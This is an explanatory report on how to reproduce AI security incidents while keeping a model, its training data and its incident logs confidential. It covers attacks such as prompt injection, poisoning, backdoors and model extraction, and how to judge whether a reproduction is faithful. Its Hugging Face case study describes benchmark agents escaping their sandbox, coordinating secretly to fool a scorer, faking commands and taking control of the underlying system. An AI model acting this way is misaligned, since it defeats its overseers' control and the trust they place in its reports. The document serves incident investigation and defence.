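# Reproducing an AI security incident without exposing the model or its training data

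## What reproducing an incident means and what must stay secret

Reproducing an AI security incident means making the attacked system fail again in the same way, under controlled, observable conditions. Security engineers routinely do this with ordinary software by running the vulnerable version of a program on the malicious file and seeing what breaks. For an AI system, the equivalent materials are the model, its training data, and the record of what the attacker and the users typed into it. The organisation that holds these materials usually has good reasons not to share any of them.

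In this report, the original model is the model that was running when the incident happened, and the owner is the organisation that holds that model and its training data. The investigator is whoever tries to reproduce the incident, and may work for the owner or be an outsider with only a user account.

### Incidents and vulnerabilities

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) sets out a reporting scheme for AI security incidents, on which ETSI, a European standards body, later based a standard. The paper defines an AI security incident as an event, or a series of events, that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to harm. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information, integrity means that information stays accurate and complete, and availability means that authorised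 users can use the system when they need it. Harm means injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system or its protections that an attacker can exploit. It can exist for years without leading to an incident. A researcher who gets a chatbot to break its safety rules in a laboratory, without harming anyone, has found a vulnerability but has not caused an incident.

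Other bodies define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. Those of the EU AI Act and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, require harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near misses. This difference matters less for reproduction than one might expect, because the aim is always to reproduce the event in the first half of the definition, not the harm. An investigator looking into an attack on a hospital's system, for example, wants to reproduce the breach without injuring a patient again.

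One vulnerability can lead to many incidents. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of a particular string that makes a large language model (LLM) repeat sensitive text from its training data. The string exploits a general vulnerability, which is that LLMs memorise some of their training data and the right input can bring it out. Each product that runs a model with this vulnerability can have a separate incident, with its own attacker and victims. An incident can also result from two vulnerabilities combined. For example, an assistant that follows instructions hidden in a web page may do little damage until someone also gives it permission to send email.

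General weaknesses of this sort are already well documented, and almost every model has some of them. But nobody can tell from them whether a particular malicious input will work on a particular model. That depends on features the model happened to learn, which can vary even with the random numbers used to start its training. The useful knowledge is therefore in the details of the incident (which input, which version, which settings), which an owner is most likely to withhold.

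### Where the cause lies

The cause of an incident can be an input, the model's training or the system around the model, and the investigator needs different materials in each case.

Some attacks work through the model's input. An attacker can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and make a classifier misclassify it, or slightly change a malicious file so that a malware detector lets it through. With LLMs, a common form is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In these attacks, the input is the most valuable piece of evidence, and it is often short enough to paste. The difficulty is finding a model that reacts to it as the original did.

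If the attacker tampered with training instead, running the same input on another model usually won't reproduce the incident, because the fault is in what the affected model learned. In data poisoning, the attacker slips doctored examples into the training data. A backdoor is a behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. To reproduce the incident, the investigator needs either the affected model or enough of the poisoned data to train another.

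An incident can also depend on what surrounds the model, including the code libraries, the tools it can call and the permissions it holds. Bieringer and colleagues list malicious software dependencies among the attacks seen in practice, and these can compromise a system without changing anything the model has learned. The surroundings matter most for agents, AI systems that act through tools such as a browser or a terminal. An agent can do damage because of its current state, even without malicious input at that moment. Bieringer and colleagues know of no reporting procedure that captures enough of an agent's operating context to reproduce its vulnerabilities.

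Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework for agent incidents by Ezell and co-authors that uses different categories. It separates system factors, such as training data, from contextual factors, such as injected prompts and tool access, and adds cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. This groups prompts with tools. Separating them helps with reproduction, because an investigator can copy a prompt but has to rebuild a tool.

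Investigators may not know at the start what kind of cause they are dealing with. A thief can get a working copy of a model by copying the file, or by querying the model many times and training another model on the answers. Bieringer and colleagues report that practitioners tend not to distinguish the two because the damage is the same. They also warn that it may be impossible to prove exactly what caused a failure. Finding a malicious sample does not prove that the attack affected the model.

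### Who wants a reproduction

The owner wants to find the cause and then check that the repair works. People harmed by the incident want to show that the system did what they say it did, and they usually have only their own side of the conversation.

Other developers want to know whether their models have the same weakness, but they may well never hear of it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

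Regulators want an account quickly. Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days otherwise. Two days is very little time to reproduce an incident, and the European Commission's reporting template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, initially requires only the likely cause, with the definitive cause left to a final report. A court has to decide who is liable later still, which is hard while the technical origin of the failure is in doubt.

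These people need different kinds of reproduction. A developer at another company can learn enough by seeing the mechanism work on any comparable model. A court deciding whether a particular model disclosed a particular person's records needs that model, or something demonstrably linked to it.

### What the owner stands to lose

The first thing to protect is the model, including its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what it does), its design, its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation), and its behaviour. Behaviour matters because anyone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them. According to Bieringer and colleagues, owners can at present protect a model only as a business asset and not as intellectual property. If that is right, owners rely on secrecy for much of the protection that a patent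 or copyright would otherwise provide, which makes a leak harder to undo.

The training data may hold personal records or text that the owner paid for. It can leak even if the owner never shares the data files, because the model can repeat parts of it and a copy of the model may contain some of it.

The third secret is the incident record, which consists of prompts, logs and user data. Investigators need it to find a cause, because it shows how people used the system, what an agent did and who changed its permissions. But the logs also contain whatever users confided, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information after an organisation had pseudonymised it. Some records are illegal to share. Longpre and colleagues give the example of a model that generates child sexual abuse material, where possessing or submitting the evidence can be a crime.

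The three overlap. When an LLM has recited its training data to an attacker, the log of the incident contains some of that data. A record detailed enough for an investigator to repeat the attack would also let anyone else who obtained it repeat the attack on a live system. In ordinary software, the finder of a flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period while the vendor fixes it, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. A careless reproduction can also meet the definition of a new incident, since it breaches the confidentiality of an AI system and may break personal data or intellectual property law.

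### A wish list that pulls both ways

The conflict shows in how Bieringer and colleagues built their scheme. In mid-2024 they held 30- to 60-minute calls with twelve specialists in AI red teaming (attacking a system to test it), the security industry, AI governance and market oversight, and asked what each would want in an incident report. A quarter of them asked for a detailed specification of the model, such as its weights, and one asked for the system prompt. The same wish list also includes treating the model as its owner's intellectual property.

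Three people out of twelve are too few to tell us much about the profession at large, but both requests are reasonable, and a single report cannot satisfy both. The scheme therefore lets the reporter skip any question, though a report without the model's weights may be of no use to someone who wants to reproduce the incident. Rival proposals from the OECD and from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE), do not ask for weights.

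The existing archives show that reproducible records are rare. Bieringer and colleagues reviewed nine collections, including a set of anonymous reports gathered by Grosse and co-authors, and counted their entries as of July 2026.

| Collection | Run by | Entries | Source of reports | Marked as holding reproducible incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Government | over 16,600 | Papers, media | – |
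| Huntr | Industry | over 2,300 | User submissions | Yes |
| AIRD | Industry | over 2,000 | User submissions | Yes |
| AVID | Non-profit | over 1,500 | Papers, media | – |
| AI Incident Database | Non-profit | over 1,500 | Papers, media | – |
| Deepfake DB | Academia | 200 | Media | – |
| LVEs | Academia | 136 | Papers, media, user submissions | Yes |
| Grosse and co-authors | Academia | 32 | Anonymous reports | – |
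| MITRE case studies | Government | 31 | Papers, media | – |

Three of the nine collections hold reproducible incidents, and the table marks the same three as taking submissions from registered users. This makes sense because the person who carried out an attack has the inputs needed to reproduce it, while a journalist may only be able to describe it. The division is not exact, since the AI Incident Database also accepts reports from the public. The count may also overstate how much reproducible material on AI security exists. The table marks Huntr as covering security in general rather than AI security, so many of its entries probably concern ordinary code, which people can already share and inspect. The table also doesn't show how many entries in each collection someone could rerun.

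Secrecy is only part of the reason that incident reports leave out details. The forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed have between 7 and 53 fields, and the people who fill them in want them short. Developers told the researchers that to act on a report, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

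### The methods on offer

Bieringer and colleagues write that the straightforward way to document an incident is to rerun it with the original model, pipeline and data, but the owner may have to protect these. They consider it an open question how to reproduce an incident faithfully without exposing them. Techniques for replicating a model exist, but nobody has fully assessed how much of the model or its data the replicas reveal. They knew of no work on sharing data specifically to reproduce AI security incidents.

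One option is a controlled replay, in which the model stays where it is. The investigator, or a trusted third party under a confidentiality agreement, reruns the incident on the original model and takes away only the findings.

An investigator without that access can try the attack on a substitute model, an existing and often public model that was not trained to imitate the original. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an attack made for one model to work on another. For an agent incident, the investigator may also have to rebuild the setting with mock versions of the agent's tools, files and permissions.

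The investigator can also work with a copy instead of the original model. The owner can make one by knowledge distillation, which trains a second model (the student) to match the outputs of the original (the teacher). An outsider can make one without the owner's help by model extraction, which involves sending the original many queries and recovering its parameters or behaviour from the answers.

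An owner who can't release all the data can release a small subset of it or synthetic data, which consists of artificial records with the statistical patterns of the real ones. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any single record can change a procedure's output, and an owner can apply it to a dataset or to the training of a stand-in model. Membership inference is an attack that can also be used as a test, in which the tester tries to decide from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique that could let an owner prove that the original model gave a certain output for a certain input without revealing anything else about the model.

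Any of these would also have to be quick. Bieringer and colleagues expect AI incidents to become more frequent than software incidents, because an attack may need only a new input rather than a new bug. A procedure that takes weeks of an expert's time for each incident would soon fall behind.

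## How to tell whether a reproduction is faithful

The investigator has to decide what counts as a successful reproduction before choosing a method. Seeing a system fail again doesn't establish what caused the failure or whether the original model would have done the same. Meeting a stricter standard resolves more of this uncertainty but usually requires more access to the original model, so aiming for a stricter standard than the purpose needs is wasteful.

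### Four standards

In a hypothetical incident, a hospital uses a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions "benign" or "malignant". An attacker adds a faint pattern to some photographs, and the classifier labels malignant lesions benign.

The weakest standard is that the same harm occurs. Any malignant lesion that the classifier labels as benign would meet this standard, but that proves little because every classifier makes some mistakes even when no one is attacking it.

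A reproduction is more convincing if the same attack causes the harm, so that a hospital's classifier gets the wrong answer on photographs with the attacker's pattern. But perhaps any grainy photograph would have fooled the classifier, in which case the hospital needs better cameras and a defence against this attacker would fix little.

To rule out a different cause, the investigator runs a matched control, which differs from the reproduction only in lacking the suspected cause, and checks that the harm no longer occurs. If the attacker added a pattern to photographs, for example, the control could use photographs with ordinary camera speckle as strong as that pattern.

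The strictest standard requires the copy to give the same output as the original model on every possible input. Any experiment on such a copy gives the result that the original would have given. However, this copy also reveals the most, because it has all of the behaviour that the owner wants to keep secret.

| Standard | What the investigator has to show | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Same harm | The failure happens again, by any route | Anyone who doubts that the harm is possible |
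| Same attack | The attacker's input or method produces the failure | Other developers who need a warning |
| Removal | The failure stops without the suspected cause | The owner fixing a bug, and a regulator |
| Full match | The copy agrees with the original on all inputs | A court, in principle |

An owner fixing a bug needs the removal standard, because a repair aimed at the wrong cause leaves the system vulnerable. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began posting offensive replies in July 2025. According to the Grok team's statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, the team ran ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) on the chatbot's instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines. These included instructions not to fear offending people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

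For a warning to other developers, the same-attack standard is enough, and the exact success rate hardly matters.

A regulator needs more evidence, because under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as Bieringer and colleagues describe it, providers should report the affected models and the root causes of serious incidents. Naming a root cause is a causal claim, so the evidence for it must meet the removal standard. To name the affected models, the provider must run the test on those models, not only on a related one.

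Nobody can verify that a copy of a large model fully matches the original, so a court can't have complete confidence in a copy. The realistic alternatives are to rerun the original under supervision, or to use a copy after measuring how closely it agrees with the original on inputs like the disputed one.

### Fidelity and accuracy

The usual measure of that agreement is fidelity. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define it for a stated distribution of inputs, that is, a description of which inputs occur and how often. For a classifier, if $f$ is the original, $\hat{f}$ the copy and $D$ the distribution, then

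$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\hat{f}(x) = f(x)\right].$$

In practice the investigator draws a sample of inputs from $D$, runs both models and counts how often they agree. Accuracy replaces the original's answer with the correct one, $y$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\hat{f}(x) = y\right].$$

A copy can be accurate without being faithful, because a faithful copy also reproduces the original's mistakes. Suppose the hospital's classifier is right about 90% of lesions. A copy that was right about all of them would have 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, or agreement with the original. It would be useless for reproducing the incident, which consists of wrong answers. Two models that are each 90% accurate may agree on as few as 80% of photographs if they get different ones wrong.

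Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, also measure transferability, the share of attacks made for the copy that also fool the original. They reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and criticize many for reporting too few of these measures. Transferability is the closest of these measures to what an investigator needs, but it tests attacks in the opposite direction. The investigator has an attack that worked on the original and wants to know whether it works on the copy.

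Jagielski and colleagues call two models functionally equivalent if they agree on every input, so that fidelity is 100% on any distribution. They prove that testing for this is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so no known method does it in reasonable time for all networks. According to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), it is simple to check that two networks give nearly the same output on all but about a billionth of inputs. Directly checking for agreement on every input is infeasible, and one exact method for bounding the disagreement works only on small networks. An attacker deliberately searches for rare inputs, so even that billionth may not be safe to ignore.

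Most copies are much further from a full match. Suppose the hospital's copy agrees with the original on 95% of ordinary photographs, which allows 500 disagreements in every 10,000. If ten of the 10,000 carry the attacker's pattern, the copy could disagree with the original on all ten, and they would make up a fiftieth of the disagreements. If the test sample contained no altered photographs, the 95% would not directly measure how well the copy matches the original on them.

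Jagielski and colleagues measured a gap of this kind. They trained copies of a small classifier of clothing images on its outputs for its own training images. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 67.1% of images altered to fool the original. Fixing the random starting weights and the order of the training data raised agreement only to 93.7% and 73.6%. The exact numbers come from one small, old dataset, but one would expect lower agreement on the altered images, because attacks tend to work where training data is sparse, and training does less there to make a copy match the original. Later sections cover the fidelity of copies that owners make by distillation.

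An investigator needs to know what distribution of inputs a fidelity figure was measured on, because the figure is of little use unless those inputs resemble the ones in the incident.

### Testing the cause in the hospital case

The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital takes 100 photographs of malignant lesions that both the original model and a stand-in classify correctly. The stand-in is a model trained on the original's outputs so that others can test it. The hospital adds the attacker's pattern to 50 of the photographs, chosen at random. The original misclassifies 40 of these as benign, and the stand-in misclassifies 12. As a matched control, the hospital adds ordinary speckle of the same strength to the other 50 photographs, and the stand-in misclassifies one as benign.

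The stand-in has made 13 mistakes in 100 photographs. If the pattern made no more difference than speckle, those mistakes would have fallen into the two groups by chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that 12 or more of the 13 would land among the altered photographs:

$$p = \frac{\binom{50}{12}\binom{50}{1} + \binom{50}{13}\binom{50}{0}}{\binom{100}{13}} \approx 0.0009.$$

A split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 1,100 tries, so the pattern is very probably a cause of the stand-in's mistakes. The reproduction therefore meets the removal standard.

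The stand-in matches the original poorly on this attack, both in overall success rate and on individual photographs. The attack works 24% of the time on the stand-in and 80% of the time on the original. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals are 14% to 37% and 67% to 89%, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. Even if all 12 photographs that fooled the stand-in also fooled the original, the two models would agree on only 22 of the 50 altered photographs, a fidelity of 44%. The stand-in could still agree with the original on 95% of ordinary photographs.

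The hospital can therefore use this stand-in to warn other hospitals about the pattern, but shouldn't use it to estimate how many patients the attack could have harmed or to certify a repair. At least 28 of the photographs that fooled the original didn't fool the stand-in, so a filter that cut the stand-in's failures from 12 to one might leave the original with many more.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, apply the same logic to rebuilt incidents involving AI agents. They treat an incident report as a causal claim and write the effect of a hazard $H$ on the probability of a harm $h$, for a model $M$, as

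$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)].$$

The $do$ means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard instead of just observing where it occurs. For the hospital's stand-in, the estimated effect is 24% minus 2%, or 22 percentage points. The subscript identifies the tested model, because the effect can differ between models.

The method sets five conditions. The harm must be possible in the incident run and impossible in the control, and the two runs may differ only in the hazard. If these three hold, the difference between the two harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect. The other two conditions tie the experiment to the reported event. An ordinary way of doing the task must lead to the hazard, and the investigator may not add pressure or hints that the report lacks. For prompt injection, a suitable control replaces the attacker's text with neutral text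 of equal length in the same place.

The hospital's control breaks the rule that a control must show no harm, because the stand-in got one speckled photograph wrong. That rule is reasonable for an agent, which either deletes a database or doesn't. But a classifier always makes some background errors, so the best an investigator can do is measure and subtract them.

### When the attack never works

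Suppose the stand-in had resisted the pattern every time. Zero successes do not show that the attack can't work, only that it probably doesn't work often. With no successes in $n$ runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \quad z = 1.96.$$

If an attack fails in every run, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is about 20% after 15 runs and 11% after 30. An attack that succeeds one time in ten has a 21% chance of failing in all 15 runs and a 4% chance of failing in all 30. Lowering the limit below 1% takes about 380 runs without a success, and even a 1% success rate may be too high for a product with millions of users.

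Reproducing the failure in only a few runs can also be inconclusive. Three failures in 15 incident runs against none in 15 control runs give a one-sided p of 0.11, which Wang and colleagues would call suggestive. They call a cause supported only if p is below 0.05 after correcting for testing many incidents at once, and they call an incident not reproduced if no incident run causes harm.

The bound also covers only the system the investigator built. If that system lacks something the attack needed, more runs will narrow the bound around the wrong number. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a failed replication does not show that a report is false.

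### Why the same input can give a different result

An LLM can respond differently to the same prompt because the software picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, using probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, with different temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts (refusal, partial help or full compliance) across the 20 runs. Another LLM judged the responses, so some of those differences come from the judge's inconsistency. The requests also didn't use any attack techniques, and bigger models may be more consistent. Still, trying a recorded prompt once and getting a refusal shows very little.

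Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, does not guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change one token, and the text after it then changes too. Thinking Machines got 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, as msuiche reports in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of chips also matter, especially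 for models that reason at length before answering.

The investigator should compare how often the harm occurs rather than look for an exact match with the wording in the log. Even the original model may not repeat that wording, because its output can depend on what other users were sending to the server at the time, which nobody can reconstruct.

The model may also have changed since the incident. Providers offer version-pinned access, which implies that a given name will always refer to the same model, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), third parties rarely check. The paper proposes recording the token probabilities that some services return, which can reveal a change as small as a single step of further training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes an outside user might encounter, including further training, compression of the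 weights, replacement by a distilled model and a new system prompt. An outsider who saved some token probabilities on the day of the incident could at least tell whether a later failed reproduction used the same model.

A product can behave differently even when its model has not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent in the spring of 2026. In one, a bug made the agent discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from the company's engineers, who needed more than a week to confirm the cause. Another change added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. The company's tests had shown no harm from it, and one test showed a 3% drop only after engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of tests.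 These were quality faults, not attacks, but Anthropic could not reproduce the reported problems at first even though it had the model, the code and the prompt.

Repeated tries can mislead an investigator when they are not independent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests to the wrong kind of server. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, and once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too. An investigator who made thirty tries in one session would then learn little more than from one try, and the Wilson bound, which assumes independent runs, would be far too optimistic. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

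An outsider usually lacks the system prompt too. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the team's explanation that an update had added outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. Someone who tried the same posts on the same model a day later, without those instructions, could easily have concluded that the users had made up the responses.

Alternating the incident runs with the control runs, over the same hours and with the same settings, protects the removal test from much of this, because a change in the model or the server then affects both. It doesn't help the investigator compare the reproduction's success rate with the original's. That comparison requires the model version, settings and system prompt from the time of the incident, which Wang and colleagues found public reports seldom include.

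## Replaying the incident on the original model under controlled access

The owner often still has the model version, settings and system prompt needed to reproduce the incident faithfully. A controlled replay uses them where the model is already hosted. Because this requires no copy of the model, investigators don't have to check how closely a copy matches the original, and there is no second set of weights to steal. The other methods all give up some of this fidelity or security, so a controlled replay is the standard for judging them.

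### The steps of a replay

The owner first stores the model's weights and everything else that shaped its output, such as the system prompt, sampling settings, software versions and any filters. The owner should also compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Publishing the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but it lets an investigator later check that the model on the test machine is the one the owner stored. Ideally the owner publishes it when the model goes into service, because a fingerprint made after an incident can't show which model was running at the time.

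The next step is to preserve the context and logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what to keep when someone attacks an AI agent. The list includes the agent's messages and reasoning, all the data it read or changed, the exact tool calls and responses, and the chain of people or agents who delegated the task. The paper separates what the agent could do by design from what it did during the incident. It also recommends tamper-proof storage of the agent's full context, because a planted instruction may exist only while the agent is running.

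The same list includes authentication tokens, which work like passwords. Handing live tokens to an investigator would create a new security problem. The investigator usually needs to know only which identity made each call, so the owner can cancel the tokens and replace them with labels.

The owner gives a vetted investigator one of two kinds of access. With query access, the investigator sends inputs and receives outputs while the owner runs the model. This is enough to test an attack that works through the input, if the investigator can also change the system prompt and switch off filters that weren't active during the incident. With access to a secured machine, the investigator can examine the weights or the training data but can't remove them. An investigator looking into data poisoning may need this second kind, because queries can show that a backdoor's trigger works, but finding the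 doctored examples that planted the backdoor requires searching the training data.

The investigator reruns the incident with matched controls. In the invented hospital example, the original model misclassified 40 of the 50 photographs with the attacker's pattern, but the hospital tried the speckled photographs only on the stand-in. A replay would test them on the original too. If it got two of the 50 speckled photographs wrong, the estimated effect of the pattern would be 80% minus 4%, or 76 percentage points, compared with 22 for the stand-in. The hospital could then repair the model and repeat the runs to see whether the repair works.

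Finally, the investigator releases the findings, which here could be just the two counts and the model's fingerprint. The investigator and the owner should agree on the runs in advance and publish the results of all of them. Otherwise, an owner who controls what the investigator can release could withhold the results that look worst.

### What the answers give away

A controlled replay still reveals some information, because the investigator sees the model's answers. Each "benign" or "malignant" carries at most one bit, so the answers for the hospital's 100 photographs reveal at most 100 bits, while a model with a billion 16-bit weights holds 16 billion. Releasing only the two counts reveals under 12 bits, since there are 51 × 51 possible pairs.

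Nobody could rebuild the model from a few bits of output, but those bits can still do harm if they reveal something sensitive. One answer may be enough to suggest that a particular patient's photograph was in the training data, especially if it comes with a confidence score.

LLMs reveal more because they answer in free text. An answer might contain the system prompt or a memorised record, and if the incident was a leak of training data, a successful replay leaks the same data to the investigator. To avoid this, a program on the owner's machine can compare the output with the disputed record and report only whether they match.

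The owner can also cap the number of queries and allow only the incident's inputs and agreed controls. But a tight cap can undermine the investigation, because ruling out even a 1% success rate takes hundreds of runs without a success. An investigator who can't try new inputs also can't test a rival explanation that nobody thought of beforehand.

### Secure hardware and proofs of inference

An outsider with only query access can't see which model produced the answers. The owner could quietly repair the model first, or run a different one, and then report that the attack doesn't work.

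Confidential computing makes this harder. It uses processors that isolate and encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software it has loaded, and that software can report the fingerprint of the weights. A third party can host the replay without being able to read the owner's weights, and the owner doesn't have to see the investigator's inputs, which may be private medical images.

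*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek et al., 2025) found that confidential computing reduced throughput by only 4–8% on Nvidia's H100 chips. Models that run across many chips may lose more, because the chips have to encrypt what they send each other. The investigator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to defeat its protections, which is a serious weakness if the machine is in the owner's building.

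A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in the hardware with mathematics. The owner publishes a commitment $c$, which fixes the weights $W$ without revealing them. The commitment is much like a fingerprint, except that it also mixes in a secret random number $r$. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, the owner then proves that

$$\text{there exist } W \text{ and } r \text{ such that } c = \text{Commit}(W, r) \text{ and } y = f_W(x),$$

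where $f_W$ is the model with weights $W$. The investigator can check the proof without seeing $W$ or $r$.

To produce the proof, the owner has to turn every calculation in the model into equations over whole numbers, which takes far more work than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 300 single-pass runs would take about three days. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one pass through a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. Newer systems may be faster, but proofs are still better suited to one disputed answer from a fairly small model than to a long investigation of an agent.

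Rounding is another difficulty. The whole-number version of a model differs slightly from the version that ran on the owner's chips, and a tiny numerical difference can change an LLM's answer. The investigator would have to measure how often the two versions agree before relying on a proof about the whole-number version.

Both techniques show only that a particular model gave a particular answer. They don't show that this model was running during the incident unless the owner had published its fingerprint or commitment beforehand, and they don't reduce what the answers reveal.

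### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a known software flaw. Agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike in the attacks described so far, no outsider had attacked the models, but the investigators faced the same conflict between evidence and secrecy. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

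In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline of the intrusion and an account of its causes and the planned repairs. On the same day, three outside researchers published their own findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were on the staff of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

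The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free model access. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the extent of the security breach.

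| Material | What METR's team could use | What METR's report could include |
|---|---|---|
| The internal research model | No queries | Its role, with some details of its training and use removed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Queries, with the cybersecurity filters off | Findings from the analysis |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300, with unedited reasoning | At most 30 word-for-word excerpts of reasoning, and paraphrases |
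| The agents' message board | About 1.2 million entries | Selected messages and counts |

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

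This review relied on records rather than a replay. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, and told METR that even OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it. Restricting access to a model that had just broken into another company was sensible, but it meant that nobody could rerun the incident with one condition changed. An owner could contain the model and still allow reruns by keeping a copy that runs only on an isolated machine, though few owners would want to do that within weeks of an escape.

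Without a replay, it's hard to separate causes that occur together. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Both reports treat impossible tasks as a major factor in the agents' cheating. But the unsolved tasks are also the hardest, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they reasoned. It's unclear from the records alone how much of the cheating was due to the tasks being impossible and how much to the agents having more time to look around. A replay could give some agents solvable tasks and others impossible ones, with the same limit on reasoning.

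OpenAI ran one such comparison after the incident, using a new test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With the software and system prompt from its Codex coding product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with a simpler research prompt. This suggests that the setup mattered a great deal, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It also doesn't name the model it tested, so outsiders can't tell whether the result applies to the model behind most of the attack.

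OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks an agent's risky actions before they happen, on transcripts from the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This kind of test doesn't need the original model, because the reviewer only has to read what the agent did. But the test can't show what the agents would have tried next if the reviewer had blocked them.

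METR reports several limits to its work. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would tend to overrepresent attackers. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. To check how complete this collection was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the collection covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

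The records might also be wrong. Agents had faked some of the commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious tests. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained enough control of the underlying system to alter it. METR thinks they probably didn't change much, but couldn't rule it out.

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed. Investigators who can choose should use an unrelated model for this work, but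 the owner would then have to let another developer's model read the records.

### What to record and what to disclose

The owner needs detailed records to reconstruct an incident, but doesn't have to disclose all of them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit a failure to separate recording from disclosure. An attacker could cause an incident at a company that has to report it, purely to make the company reveal trade secrets or other confidential information. Rules that require more disclosure make such an attack more valuable.

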